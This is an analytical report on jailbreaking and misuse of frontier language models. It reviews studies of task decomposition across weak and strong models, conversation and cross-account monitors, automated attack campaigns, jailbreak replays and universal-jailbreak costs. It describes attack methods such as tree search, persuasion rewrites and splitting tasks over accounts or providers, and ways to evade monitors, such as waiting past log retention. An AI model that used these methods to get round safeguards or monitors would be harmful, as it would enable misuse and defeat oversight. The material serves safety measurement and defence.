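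Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt measured this with the models of that time in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). In one task, the attacker wanted a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers wrote 100 programming problems with a model's help and chose three possible flaws for each, for 300 cases in total. Claude 3 Opus wrote a sound program without being told about the flaw, and a weaker model then added it. With Llama 2 70B as the weaker model, this succeeded in 43% of cases. Opus alone never succeeded, while Llama alone succeeded in 2% of cases from a single prompt and 3.3% when it did both steps itself, so splitting the work wasn't enough without the stronger model. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4 judged the programs instead of security experts, but only a very large judging error could explain the gap.

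A weaker model can also coordinate a stronger one. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which gpt-oss-120b planned the work and assigned narrow tasks to instances of GPT-5.2 without revealing the goal, much as the attackers in a 2025 espionage campaign had divided their work. On a set of hard security exercises, gpt-oss-120b solved none by itself and 37% to 40% as the coordinator.

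### Which model supplied the dangerous part?

When several models contribute to a text, the finished version doesn't show which of them wrote what. A page of dangerous instructions may contain harmless passages from a frontier model and one harmful passage from a helper that would have written it for anyone. To judge the frontier model's safeguards, one has to know what the attacker gained by using it. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define this capability gain as a difference:

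gain = success rate using the guarded model − success rate of the weak model alone.

The results from Jones and colleagues show how much the subtraction matters. The second column gives the better of each helper's two scores without Opus.

| Helper | Helper alone | With Claude 3 Opus | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
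| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 |

Opus scored zero by itself, so comparing the combination only with Opus would make the whole third column look like a gain. The pair with the highest score, Mistral and Opus, doesn't have the largest gain. Mixtral could already do a quarter of the tasks, and each of its two scores has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so Opus may have added almost nothing.

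A test can measure a large gain only if the helper model fails on its own. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore looked for questions that weak models got wrong, that safety-trained models refused, and that strong models answered consistently when they were willing to answer. A model generated 4,800 candidates, but only 50 biology questions remained after filtering, along with some cybersecurity questions. On the biology questions, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly. The best of the ordinary jailbreaks they tried raised this to 18.7%, and the best decomposition method raised it to 50.6%, even though GPT-5 answered only about half of the sub-questions.

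The gain is smaller than 50.6 points, because the questions were multiple-choice and the weak model could get some right by guessing. Splitting the questions helped because it got past refusals, not because it used more computation. On harmless questions, which the strong model was willing to answer directly, splitting made the results worse.

The gain also depends on which helper's results the researchers subtract. As freely available models improve, an attacker needs the guarded model for less of the work, so an old measurement may overstate what the guarded model adds. Isak and Dressman didn't subtract what an attacker could have got from a weaker model or a search engine, so their rates measure how often models supplied the components but not how much they helped. Someone who claims a jailbreak that used several models could address this by recording which model wrote each part, then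 repeating the work without the guarded one.

### Monitoring a whole conversation

A monitor that reads several messages together is more likely to recognise a divided task. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this on simulated transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts. A monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the divided tasks, while one that read the whole conversation so far caught 96%.

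The 78% is surprisingly high, given that the classifiers in *Hidden in Plain Sight* passed about 97% of the separate parts. This is probably because the monitor checked the agent's actions while the classifiers checked the user's requests, and an action can look harmful even when the request that led to it did not. The generous allowance for false alarms must have helped too.

The monitors were much worse at timing their flags. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attacker's goal. The best monitor flagged 50% of the harmful transcripts at the right time, and the one that caught 96% flagged only 17% at the right time. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. An early flag can still stop an attack, but it would often interrupt a user before there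 was good evidence against them.

Monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts in which it refused at the first harmful step, with most of the models tested. A developer may want to know who makes such requests, but the refusal has already prevented the harm, and the flag may send a private conversation to a human reviewer. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". They also warn that good results on their transcripts, all completed by one open model, are not evidence of robustness to a deliberate attacker.

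### Monitoring accounts and groups of accounts

A conversation monitor starts over with each session, but the attacker keeps everything from earlier ones. Isak and Dressman propose a detector that keeps a record for each user. Experts list in advance the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a model identifies which components the answers supplied, and the detector adds them to the user's record. It flags the user once the record contains enough components from any one list. Harmless sessions leave the record unchanged, so they can't push out earlier evidence.

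In a test on 336 scenarios, a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, and 96% of its flags were correct. The per-user record caught 75%, and about 95% of its flags were correct. The main weakness of the per-user record is that it can find only attacks whose components an expert has already listed. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues had tried a more general method that kept each user's most suspicious messages. It did better than checking messages one at a time, but an attacker could still cause more false alarms by mixing in many harmless requests.

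An attacker can evade a per-user record by opening several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that groups similar requests regardless of who sent them. When enough moderately suspicious requests collect in one group, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of the campaigns and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. The best monitor that read conversations separately caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. About 99% of requests took almost no extra time to process.

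The improvement is real, but the false-alarm rate is too high for automatic blocking on a large service. The monitor would flag 14,700 harmless conversations in every million, whereas Anthropic's final 2026 classifier design refused 500 requests per million. Attacks are also rarer in practice than in the simulation. If ten conversations in a million belonged to attacks and the monitor caught all ten, it would still flag 1,470 harmless conversations for each of them. A company could use the flags to choose conversations for closer review, but reviewers would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones.

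Grouping requests also helps against the first technique, rewording after refusals. Six red-teamers attacked the monitor for two months with full access to its workings. The monitor flagged ordinary jailbreak attempts more often as related activity built up across sessions, because the attackers reused variants of their prompts even after switching accounts. A determined attacker could still hide enough evidence to complete part of a task.

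This kind of monitoring requires a company to compare each user's conversations with other users' and to keep them long enough to detect a slow campaign. With Anthropic's 30-day retention, an attacker who waited longer than that between steps might have their earlier conversations deleted before the next one. A list of components takes up less space and reveals less of what a user wrote, so a company could keep it for longer. But the company would then have a long-term record of what each customer might be able to do, including customers who had done nothing wrong.

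### Spreading the work over several providers

Monitoring across accounts depends on some sign that the requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a service can't link an attacker's accounts and the attacker can retry, even an ideal monitor can't reliably stop tasks split across those accounts without blocking many ordinary requests. Stronger identity checks would make accounts easier to link, but they would reduce privacy and limit access for people who can't or won't identify themselves.

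Even with perfect identity checks, a company wouldn't know what a user had asked another company's models. OpenAI can't search Anthropic's logs, and neither company can inspect a model running on the attacker's own computer. Isak and Dressman didn't test multiple accounts or a mixture of model families. They expect an attacker who sent each step to the model least likely to refuse it would succeed more often than they did. Companies could share information about suspicious users, but a false alarm at one company might then lock an innocent person out of all of them.

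The objection is strong against monitoring, but it doesn't make the other safeguards useless. Only a few companies offer frontier models, and each applies its own refusals and classifiers to the steps that need one. Some dangerous tasks also include a step that is recognisably harmful on its own. A classifier can block that step without knowing about the others, and the attacker then has to find a less guarded model that can do it.

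## Automated attack campaigns and their success rates

Researchers can set an attacking model to work on thousands of harmful requests and count how many get a harmful answer. They report the result as an attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts.

Researchers have no standard definition of an attempt or a success when they report attack success rates. Some count each prompt as an attempt, while others count a whole search that sends dozens of prompts as one. Success is even harder to define. Most teams can't read tens of thousands of answers, so they usually use an AI model, called a judge model, to decide whether a response counts as harmful.

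In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence reports an automated attack campaign against Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Franco published the paper in June and later revised it, replacing the judges and adding Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September.

### Four kinds of attack on three models

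The campaign started from 7,826 harmful "intents", short statements of what an attacker might want. They fall into ten categories, ranging from insults and market manipulation to malware and child exploitation. Franco tried four families of attack. Static obfuscation disguises the request in a fixed way, such as with an encoding, a cipher or a stock role-play template. One-shot persuasion rewrites the request once, with an appeal to authority or a hypothetical, without using the target's reply. Iterative refinement uses each refusal to rewrite the prompt and try again. Tree search develops several rewrites at once, drops the weak ones and expands those that came closest to working.

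An openly available model with its refusals removed acted as the attacker, so no human expert was needed. While each attack ran, a scoring model flagged apparent successes. Five judge models from five companies, none of them Anthropic, then assessed the flagged answers. Franco counted an answer as a jailbreak if at least four of the five rated it harmful.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
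|---|---|---|---|
| Static obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative refinement (partial) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The refinement row covers only 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, so its two figures aren't directly comparable. The other rows cover the full set of intents for every model tested.

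Adaptive attacks clearly did better than static ones, but the amount of effort per attempt varies widely between rows. Franco tried six static disguises on every intent and counted each as a separate attempt, which lowers the success rate. Counted by intent, the 80 successes against Opus 4.8 cover at most 1.0% of the 7,826 intents, and the 17 against Fable 5 cover at most 0.2%. A persuasion attempt is one rewrite, while a refinement attempt could use up to 96 prompts (12 rounds in eight parallel streams) and a tree search with Franco's settings could use about two dozen. Against Opus 4.8, single persuasive prompts had more than a third as many successes as full tree searches.

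The static row is also the closest thing to a public test of character substitution on Fable 5. It suggests that encodings and ciphers seldom work on their own, but it doesn't show whether the classifiers caught them or the model refused them or failed to read them. Franco's list of disguises doesn't mention look-alike letters. The campaign also tested each family separately, whereas Pliny described a combination.

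### Where each model gave way

The three models failed on different subjects. Tree search succeeded on 11.4% of the cybersecurity intents against Opus 4.8, but on 0.6% against Fable 5 and 1.1% against Fable 5.1. The gap was wider for exploit development, where 21.9% of all persuasion and tree search attempts worked on Opus 4.8 and none worked on either Fable model.

That is what we would expect if classifiers aimed at cyberattacks were working. It also exposes a weakness in fallback, because a disguised request that Fable 5's classifiers block may still succeed on Opus 4.8.

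Attacks on Fable 5 succeeded most often on misinformation, at 21.7% of attempts, which was the highest misinformation rate of the three models. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded most often on psychological manipulation (45.6%), white-collar crime (31.7%) and violence or gore (27.6%). Protection on these subjects depends mostly on the model's own refusals.

Franco concludes that even the most tested frontier models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". This seems fair for misinformation and insults, but it's a stretch for cyberattacks on Fable 5, where tree search succeeded four times in about 730 attempts. The headline rate counts a gory scene the same as working ransomware, and the campaign didn't measure how much any of the answers would have helped an attacker.

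### The empty replies

Across the persuasion and tree search attacks, Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty reply to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to only 56.1%. Because an empty reply can never count as harmful, Franco also calculated the rate of harmful replies among answered attempts alone.

| Attack and model | All attempts | Answered attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 10.13% |
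| Tree search, Fable 5 | 5.02% | 9.74% |
| Tree search, Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 3.07% |
| Persuasion, Fable 5 | 0.42% | 0.69% |
| Persuasion, Fable 5.1 | 7.63% | 9.50% |

The order of the models stays the same, but the gaps between them under tree search change considerably. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 shrinks from 3.5 points to 0.4, which is within sampling error. Fable 5.1, which was almost level with Opus 4.8, is now clearly weaker. Under persuasion, the three models remain far apart. Franco infers that Fable 5's advantage against tree search came largely from declining to reply.

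Whether that should count against Fable 5 depends on why the replies were empty. A model that refuses usually writes a sentence or two to say so. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when a classifier flagged a request sent through Anthropic's API, the customer got a refusal and no answer unless they had switched on the fallback to Opus 4.8. The article also says that Vals AI, an independent evaluator, saw nearly every biology and cybersecurity question refused. Franco also used an API, through a hosted gateway, so some of the empty replies are probably classifier blocks.

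If so, the campaign tested more of Fable 5's protection than Franco's list of limitations suggests. Franco writes that the results don't model production safeguards such as system prompts, output filters and monitoring. But the classifiers are part of the Fable 5 service, and an ordinary customer can't turn them off.

Classifier blocks can't easily explain all the empty replies. Cybersecurity makes up about 9% of the intents, and physical safety, which includes drugs and dangerous instructions, about 11%. Blocking every attempt in both categories would account for only a fifth of attempts, but 44% came back empty. The classifiers may also have blocked harmless-looking subjects, given their wide safety margin. Technical faults could also have caused some empty replies. A routing bug halted Fable 5's refinement campaign partway through, and Franco's credits ran out during an attempt at the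 same campaign on Fable 5.1. Counting empty replies by subject would help separate these causes, since blocks should cluster in cybersecurity and biology, while faults should be spread evenly.

Blocked and refused requests both belong in the denominator because they are equally useless to an attacker, but requests that failed for technical reasons do not. If the technical failures were spread evenly across the intents, Fable 5's true success rate under tree search is between 5.02% and 9.74%. Its rate under persuasion is between 0.42% and 0.69%, and even the higher figure is well below the rate for either of the other models.

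### How the judges change the result

In the study's first version, two votes from a panel of three judges were enough to confirm an answer. One judge confirmed 99% to 100% of the answers it assessed, so in practice an answer needed only one more vote. Tree search then had a success rate of 11.51% against Opus 4.8 and 6.10% against Fable 5. With the new panel, these rates fell to 8.52% and 5.02% for the same number of attempts. Most of the other counts also fell, but the number of successful refinements against Fable 5 rose from 162 to 177, so the new panel is stricter overall and more lenient about some answers.

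Franco kept every vote, so the results can be recalculated under other rules. These figures combine persuasion and tree search, and each column gives the success rate if an answer needs at least that many votes to count as a success.

| Model | 1 vote | 2 votes | 3 votes | 4 votes | 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
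| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most resistant model under every rule. Opus 4.8 is the least resistant if one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 is the least resistant if the rule requires three or more. In the table, going from four votes to five cuts the rate by a factor of 4.2 for Opus 4.8, 3.3 for Fable 5 and 2.0 for Fable 5.1, although Franco writes that the factor is similar for every model. The five-vote rates depend heavily on one judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which called 20.0% of the flagged answers harmful, while the other four judges ranged from 58.3% to 66.5%.

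A panel of judges helps most when its members make different mistakes. The four judges other than Gemini agreed with one another on 81% to 89% of answers. Some of that agreement must come from answers that were clear, but models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes, and a vote can't correct an error that four of the five judges share.

When real successes are rare, even a small error rate in judging can greatly inflate the measured success rate. Suppose a judge catches every harmful answer and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 33 of 7,826 answers are truly harmful, as in the persuasion campaign against Fable 5, the judge will flag those 33 and about 78 harmless ones. The measured rate would be 1.4% instead of 0.42%, and seven in ten of the reported jailbreaks would be mistakes. A second round of judging removes many of these. In Franco's campaigns, the panel rejected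 84.5% of the refinement successes that the first scorer had flagged against Opus 4.8.

The second-round panel sees only the answers that the first scorer flagged, so it can't recover harmful answers that the scorer missed. Fable 5.1's 8.75% result under tree search may be too low for this reason. That campaign was the only one in which the attacking model also did the scoring, and the panel confirmed 93.8% of its flags, compared with 54% to 60% in the other two tree searches. Such a high confirmation rate may mean that the scorer flagged only the obvious cases.

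Judges can also misjudge an answer's content. A common error is to count an answer as a successful jailbreak when it opens with "Sure, here is" but offers nothing useful. Another is to accept fluent instructions that wouldn't work, since a judge without laboratory or security expertise may not notice the flaws.

The opposite pattern, in which an answer opens safely and then complies, is harder to classify. Franco read a random sample of Fable 5.1's persuasion answers that all five judges had called harmful, and found that about a fifth began by refusing or by taking an educational tone. These mostly went on to supply what the request had asked for. In one, which anyone reading only the opening would have marked as safe, the model said it couldn't help because the request described emotional abuse, then listed the manipulation tactics as things "to recognise".

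Franco counts such answers as jailbreaks. This is often right, because a disclaimer doesn't make instructions less usable. But a proper safe completion can take the same form, and a list of warning signs might also be what someone in an abusive relationship needs. A judge that has only the labels "harmful" and "harmless" may not be able to tell the two apart. They differ in how much operational detail they contain, so the judge needs a scoring guide written for the particular request.

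Franco found no systematic over-counting in small samples. For the persuasion and tree-search results, human reviewers have not yet checked a large sample of answers from all three models.

### Did Fable 5.1 become easier to persuade?

In the study, persuasion had a 7.63% success rate against Fable 5.1 and a 0.42% success rate against its predecessor. A single rewritten prompt was therefore about 18 times as likely to work against the newer model.

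The two rounds are not directly comparable because Franco changed the attacking model from a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8. A stronger attacker would raise the success rate against Fable 5.1 even if the target had not changed. Franco gives three reasons to think the new attacker doesn't fully explain the difference. First, the two attackers are close in size and lineage. Second, success on child-safety intents under tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, which a stronger attacker shouldn't cause. Third, a stronger attacker should help about equally in every attack family, but the gap was large for persuasion and, among answered prompts, "exactly zero" for tree search.

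That last figure conflicts with the study's results table, which gives 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1. The difference is too large for sampling error. A weaker form of the argument still holds, since the ratio is only 1.2 under tree search, compared with almost 14 for answered persuasion prompts. But the new attacker could account for the entire tree-search gap. A better writer also may not help equally everywhere. It might matter most where the attacker gets only one try, since a tree search can make up for a clumsy first prompt.

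Anthropic's own tests are consistent with Franco's. In its system card for the new model, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which shares Fable 5.1's weights, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. The company also says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, which may partly explain why Fable 5.1 answered more of Franco's prompts.

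Anthropic's "somewhat more often" is a much smaller difference than Franco's 18 times. The two results needn't conflict, because Anthropic's standard set consists of harmful requests without an adaptive attacker, but they are better evidence of the direction of the difference than of its size. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in its chat service's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, and Franco's tests didn't model system prompts. Franco hasn't run the newer attacker against Fable 5, a test that would show how much of the gap is due to the target model.

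### What a 0.42% success rate means over many tries

Fable 5's rate under persuasion works out at one success in 237 attempts. An attacker can keep trying, so the chance of at least one success is more informative than the chance on a single try. If every try has an independent 0.42% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

1 − (1 − 0.0042)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.34,

or about 34%. It takes 165 tries to reach an even chance. At Fable 5.1's rate of 7.63%, nine tries are enough.

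The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that tries are independent. Franco's 0.42% is an average over 7,826 different intents, each tried once. Every intent might have had the same small chance, in which case 100 tries at any of them would succeed about a third of the time. Or 33 intents might succeed every time and the other 7,793 never, so repeating an attempt at one of the 7,793 would not help an attacker. Both possibilities produce the same table. In an intermediate case, where a tenth of the intents have a 4.2% chance per try and the rest have none, about 9.9% of the intents would have succeeded at least once after 100 tries each.

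The tree searches give some evidence that intents differ in this way. Against both Fable models, about half of the successes came at the first of three steps, and the yield had fallen sharply by the third. If every intent had the same chance on every prompt, the later steps should have done at least as well, because the search normally sends more prompts at those steps and can use earlier replies to improve them. More likely, the easy intents succeeded at the first step and most of the others kept failing. Success also varied by subject, and persuasion against Fable 5 never succeeded on privacy, cybersecurity or intellectual property.

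The 34% figure is nearly right for an attacker who will accept any harmful answer, as someone who wants a screenshot to post probably would. An attacker who picks 100 of Franco's intents at random and tries each once has about a one-in-three chance of at least one success, however the easy intents are distributed. The chance is much lower for someone who needs one particular dangerous answer, if that answer is among the well-defended ones.

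Changing the attack between tries can improve those odds, as the higher rates for tree search suggest. But repeated tries leave a record, and a provider that notices it can close the account long before the hundredth try. Franco's campaign didn't include that kind of monitoring.

### 0DIN's replay of known jailbreaks

0DIN pays researchers for jailbreaks and runs its whole collection against each new model when it comes out. 130 jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Its blog post doesn't give the total number tested, so these counts can't be converted into success rates.

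The missing total is probably 1,683 probes per report, based on 0DIN's scorecards. 0DIN's *claude-fable-5* lists three test reports with 5,049 probes in total, of which 33 (0.65%) succeeded. That averages 1,683 probes and 11 successes per report. 0DIN's *claude-opus-4-7* gives that model a score of 7.7%, which matches 130 successes out of 1,683 probes. If Opus 4.8 was tested with the same number of probes, its 91 successes would be a rate of 5.4%.

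The fit is good but still an inference. The Opus 4.7 scorecard also gives an average success rate of 11.26% over 18 reports, which averaged about 1,384 probes each, so run size evidently varied.

It's also unclear what counts as one probe. *0DIN's Real-World Jailbreak Benchmark* (Figueroa, 2025) describes each probe as a replay of one confirmed jailbreak, and 0DIN had just over 450 of them at the time. The company still advertises "400+" on its scorecards. Either the collection has grown nearly fourfold or the scanner runs each jailbreak several times, perhaps in different versions. If it repeats jailbreaks, the 11 successes might come from fewer than 11 distinct ones.

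Figueroa reported 38 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4 in July 2025. That was 38 out of 450, or 8.4%, slightly worse than the 7.7% for Opus 4.7. The counts alone, 38 for Opus 4 and 130 for Opus 4.7, misleadingly suggest a steep decline in safety.

The fall from 130 to 11 probably overstates how much harder Fable 5 is to attack. A jailbreak earns a bounty if it scores at least 70% on any model in the programme, so the collection consists of attacks that worked on models available at the time. Some of the newer ones may have been found on Opus 4.7, but none were developed on Fable 5, which had only just come out. Developers can also train against known attacks. Replaying old attacks is therefore a good test of whether known weaknesses have been fixed, but it doesn't reliably predict how well a new model will resist new attacks. 0DIN calls the 11 a minimum because the shutdown ended its testing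 early.

### Cisco's multi-turn tests

In *Proprietary Problems*, a study from the networking company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five companies with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. In the multi-turn attacks, the attacker could rephrase after a refusal, adopt a persona, divide the task or escalate gradually. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

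Five Claude models had attack success rates of 2.19% to 3.64% in single-turn tests and 11.16% to 16.20% in multi-turn tests. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 2.74% in single-turn tests to 24.68% in multi-turn tests, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. A setting could matter as much as the choice of model. Turning on reasoning mode lowered the multi-turn rate for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.30% to 43.47%.

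Having a conversation may not explain the whole difference between the two rates. For three Amazon models, attack success rates were 26 to 35 points lower in the multi-turn tests, yet more turns shouldn't hurt an attacker, who could always stop after the first message. The single prompts must therefore have differed from the conversations in some other way, such as their subjects or the tricks they used, and the same differences could have widened the gap for the other models. Conley and Chang emphasise a safer conclusion, that a good single-turn score doesn't guarantee a good multi-turn one.

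The absolute success rates also need careful interpretation. Cisco's team deliberately included prompts that had worked well before. Conley and Chang took their success labels from an existing dataset without judging the answers again. They also count 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, nearly five per conversation, so the share of conversations with at least one successful attack could be higher than the reported rates. The tests covered models without the filters and system prompts of a finished product, and did not include Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.

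Cisco's report came out in May 2026, but the results drew wider attention in July. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco researchers had drawn information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline also includes the claim that attack success rates "hit 88%". In Cisco's report, 88% is the success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning across all the subjects tested, not a rate for biological weapons or for any of the three chatbots named in the article.

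### Why the rates can't be pooled

The campaigns define an attempt differently. For tree search, it is a whole search on one intent. For 0DIN, it is a replay of an attack that had already worked on some model, and for Cisco, it is part of a conversation. The 97% from Hagendorff and colleagues, as explained earlier, is not a rate per attempt. The campaigns also differ in their subjects, in their rules for success and in how many of the developer's safeguards were running. Averaging their rates would give a number that depends mainly on which campaign sent the most prompts.

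Even within a single study, the success rate depends on which attacks are counted. Across all four of Franco's attack families, 620 of 66,374 attempts against Fable 5 succeeded, a rate of 0.93%. Static obfuscation accounted for 71% of those attempts and almost none of the successes, and excluding it raises the rate to 3.1%. In the first version of the paper, Franco pooled all the families by subject, and the highest success rate against Opus 4.8 was 11.5%, on phishing and ransomware. In the revision, Franco pooled only persuasion and tree search, and the rate for the same subject was 26.7%, even though the judging was stricter.

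Comparisons within a campaign are more trustworthy than comparisons between campaigns because both models face the same prompts and judges. In two separate campaigns, old, fixed attacks worked less often on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8. Franco's static disguises succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Fable 5, while 0DIN's collection succeeded 91 and 11 times, respectively. Fable 5's advantage is least certain against adaptive attacks, because its 3.5-point lead under tree search depends on replies that nobody has explained.

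## Expert searches for universal jailbreaks

An attack success rate averages over many requests, most of which fail. That average matters much less once someone has a universal jailbreak, because they can reuse it across a class of requests. Safeguard testers therefore also measure how much work it takes to find the first universal jailbreak.

Finding a universal jailbreak is harder than getting a single harmful answer, because the same technique has to keep working as the requests change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains why the company concentrates on universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity. A serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns with the model, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each turn has to put effort into every one. If each jailbreak took 15 minutes to find, an attack of 200 turns would require 50 hours of searching. A universal jailbreak that took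 six hours to find would cover all 200 turns, and the attacker could use it again the next day.

The time needed to find a jailbreak can also show progress that the success rate misses. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, Xander Davies reported that testers had broken every system they tried. But for some models, the time needed to find a jailbreak had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Davies attributed the gains to engineering work on safeguards. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

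The time testers report needing to find a jailbreak depends on how much of the system they could see. A search that takes six hours for a specialist who can watch the classifiers at work may take an outsider weeks.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested the flagship models of four companies in the summer of 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, started from 67 techniques, most of them taken from papers, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote these because developers tend to block prompts that circulate word for word. Some techniques carry the harmful request, while others add a persona, an encoding or a scripted follow-up. The researchers drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500.

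The test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for technical details that have little legitimate use, and half stated a harmful aim openly. A judge model scored each answer on whether it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of a checklist of harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if it passed all three checks. The third check ignored harmless content, so a general safety explanation would not pass.

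Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested them in three stages in each domain. A combination first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones. They tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and called a combination universal for a given model and domain if it succeeded on at least 75%, or 54 requests.

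| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200, if one exists |

The researchers tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic brought it back with the extra cybersecurity classifier. They also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak for either.

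Experience made a large difference on the two weaker models. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The expert had not tailored the combinations to any model and had to spread them evenly over the main attack types, so someone concentrating on one model might have done better.

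### How FAR.AI estimates the cost

Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what they spent on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. For Grok 4.5, 63 jailbreaks at an average of $58 each comes to about $3,650 in total.

An average of this kind can mislead in two ways. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and 63 finds may be small variations on a few ideas. The researchers therefore also modelled an attacker who works through the combinations one at a time, tries each on eight requests and runs a longer test of about 100 requests on those that do well. The expected cost is roughly

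price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt costs 5 cents, one combination in ten passes the short test and one in 50 is universal. The attacker makes 8 attempts on every combination and 95 more on each one that passes, an average of 17.5 per combination. Trying 50 combinations therefore takes 875 attempts and costs about $44. The researchers also raise the estimate when the successful combinations resemble one another, because a model with one weakness is harder to break by random search than a model with ten.

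By this method, a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206 in the four domains where the search found any, and one of Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $307 to $581. An attacker who skipped the short test would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. These estimates therefore depend heavily on assumptions about how the attacker works, but the models ranked in the same order by cost under every setting the researchers tried.

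The $14,200 figure is a lower bound on the cost of a jailbreak of Fable 5, not an estimate of it. If a share *p* of all combinations worked, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the researchers could be 95% confident that no more than about three combinations in 1,000 work, and they converted this limit into dollars. The true cost could be far higher, and it is possible that no combination of these techniques works. But the null result is also compatible with as many as about 300,000 working combinations (0.3% of 100 million), which a random search would rarely hit.

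The $14,200 bound mostly reflects how much searching FAR.AI did. Timm and colleagues give the same figure for Fable 5, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where the random search found nothing against any of the four, so it can't show which of these defences is strongest. Comparing $58 with $14,200 also mixes an average with a statistical limit. On the more consistent measure, the gap between Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 is still at least 69-fold in cybersecurity and at least 139-fold in chemistry.

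FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". The technical paper doesn't support the claim about every domain. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in at least one domain. It reports that most universal jailbreaks from random search worked in only one domain, and that none were found for Grok 4.5 in biology.

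The prices exclude labour and the cost of building FAR.AI's software. Someone without that software would have to write an equivalent or do the work by hand, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would spend.

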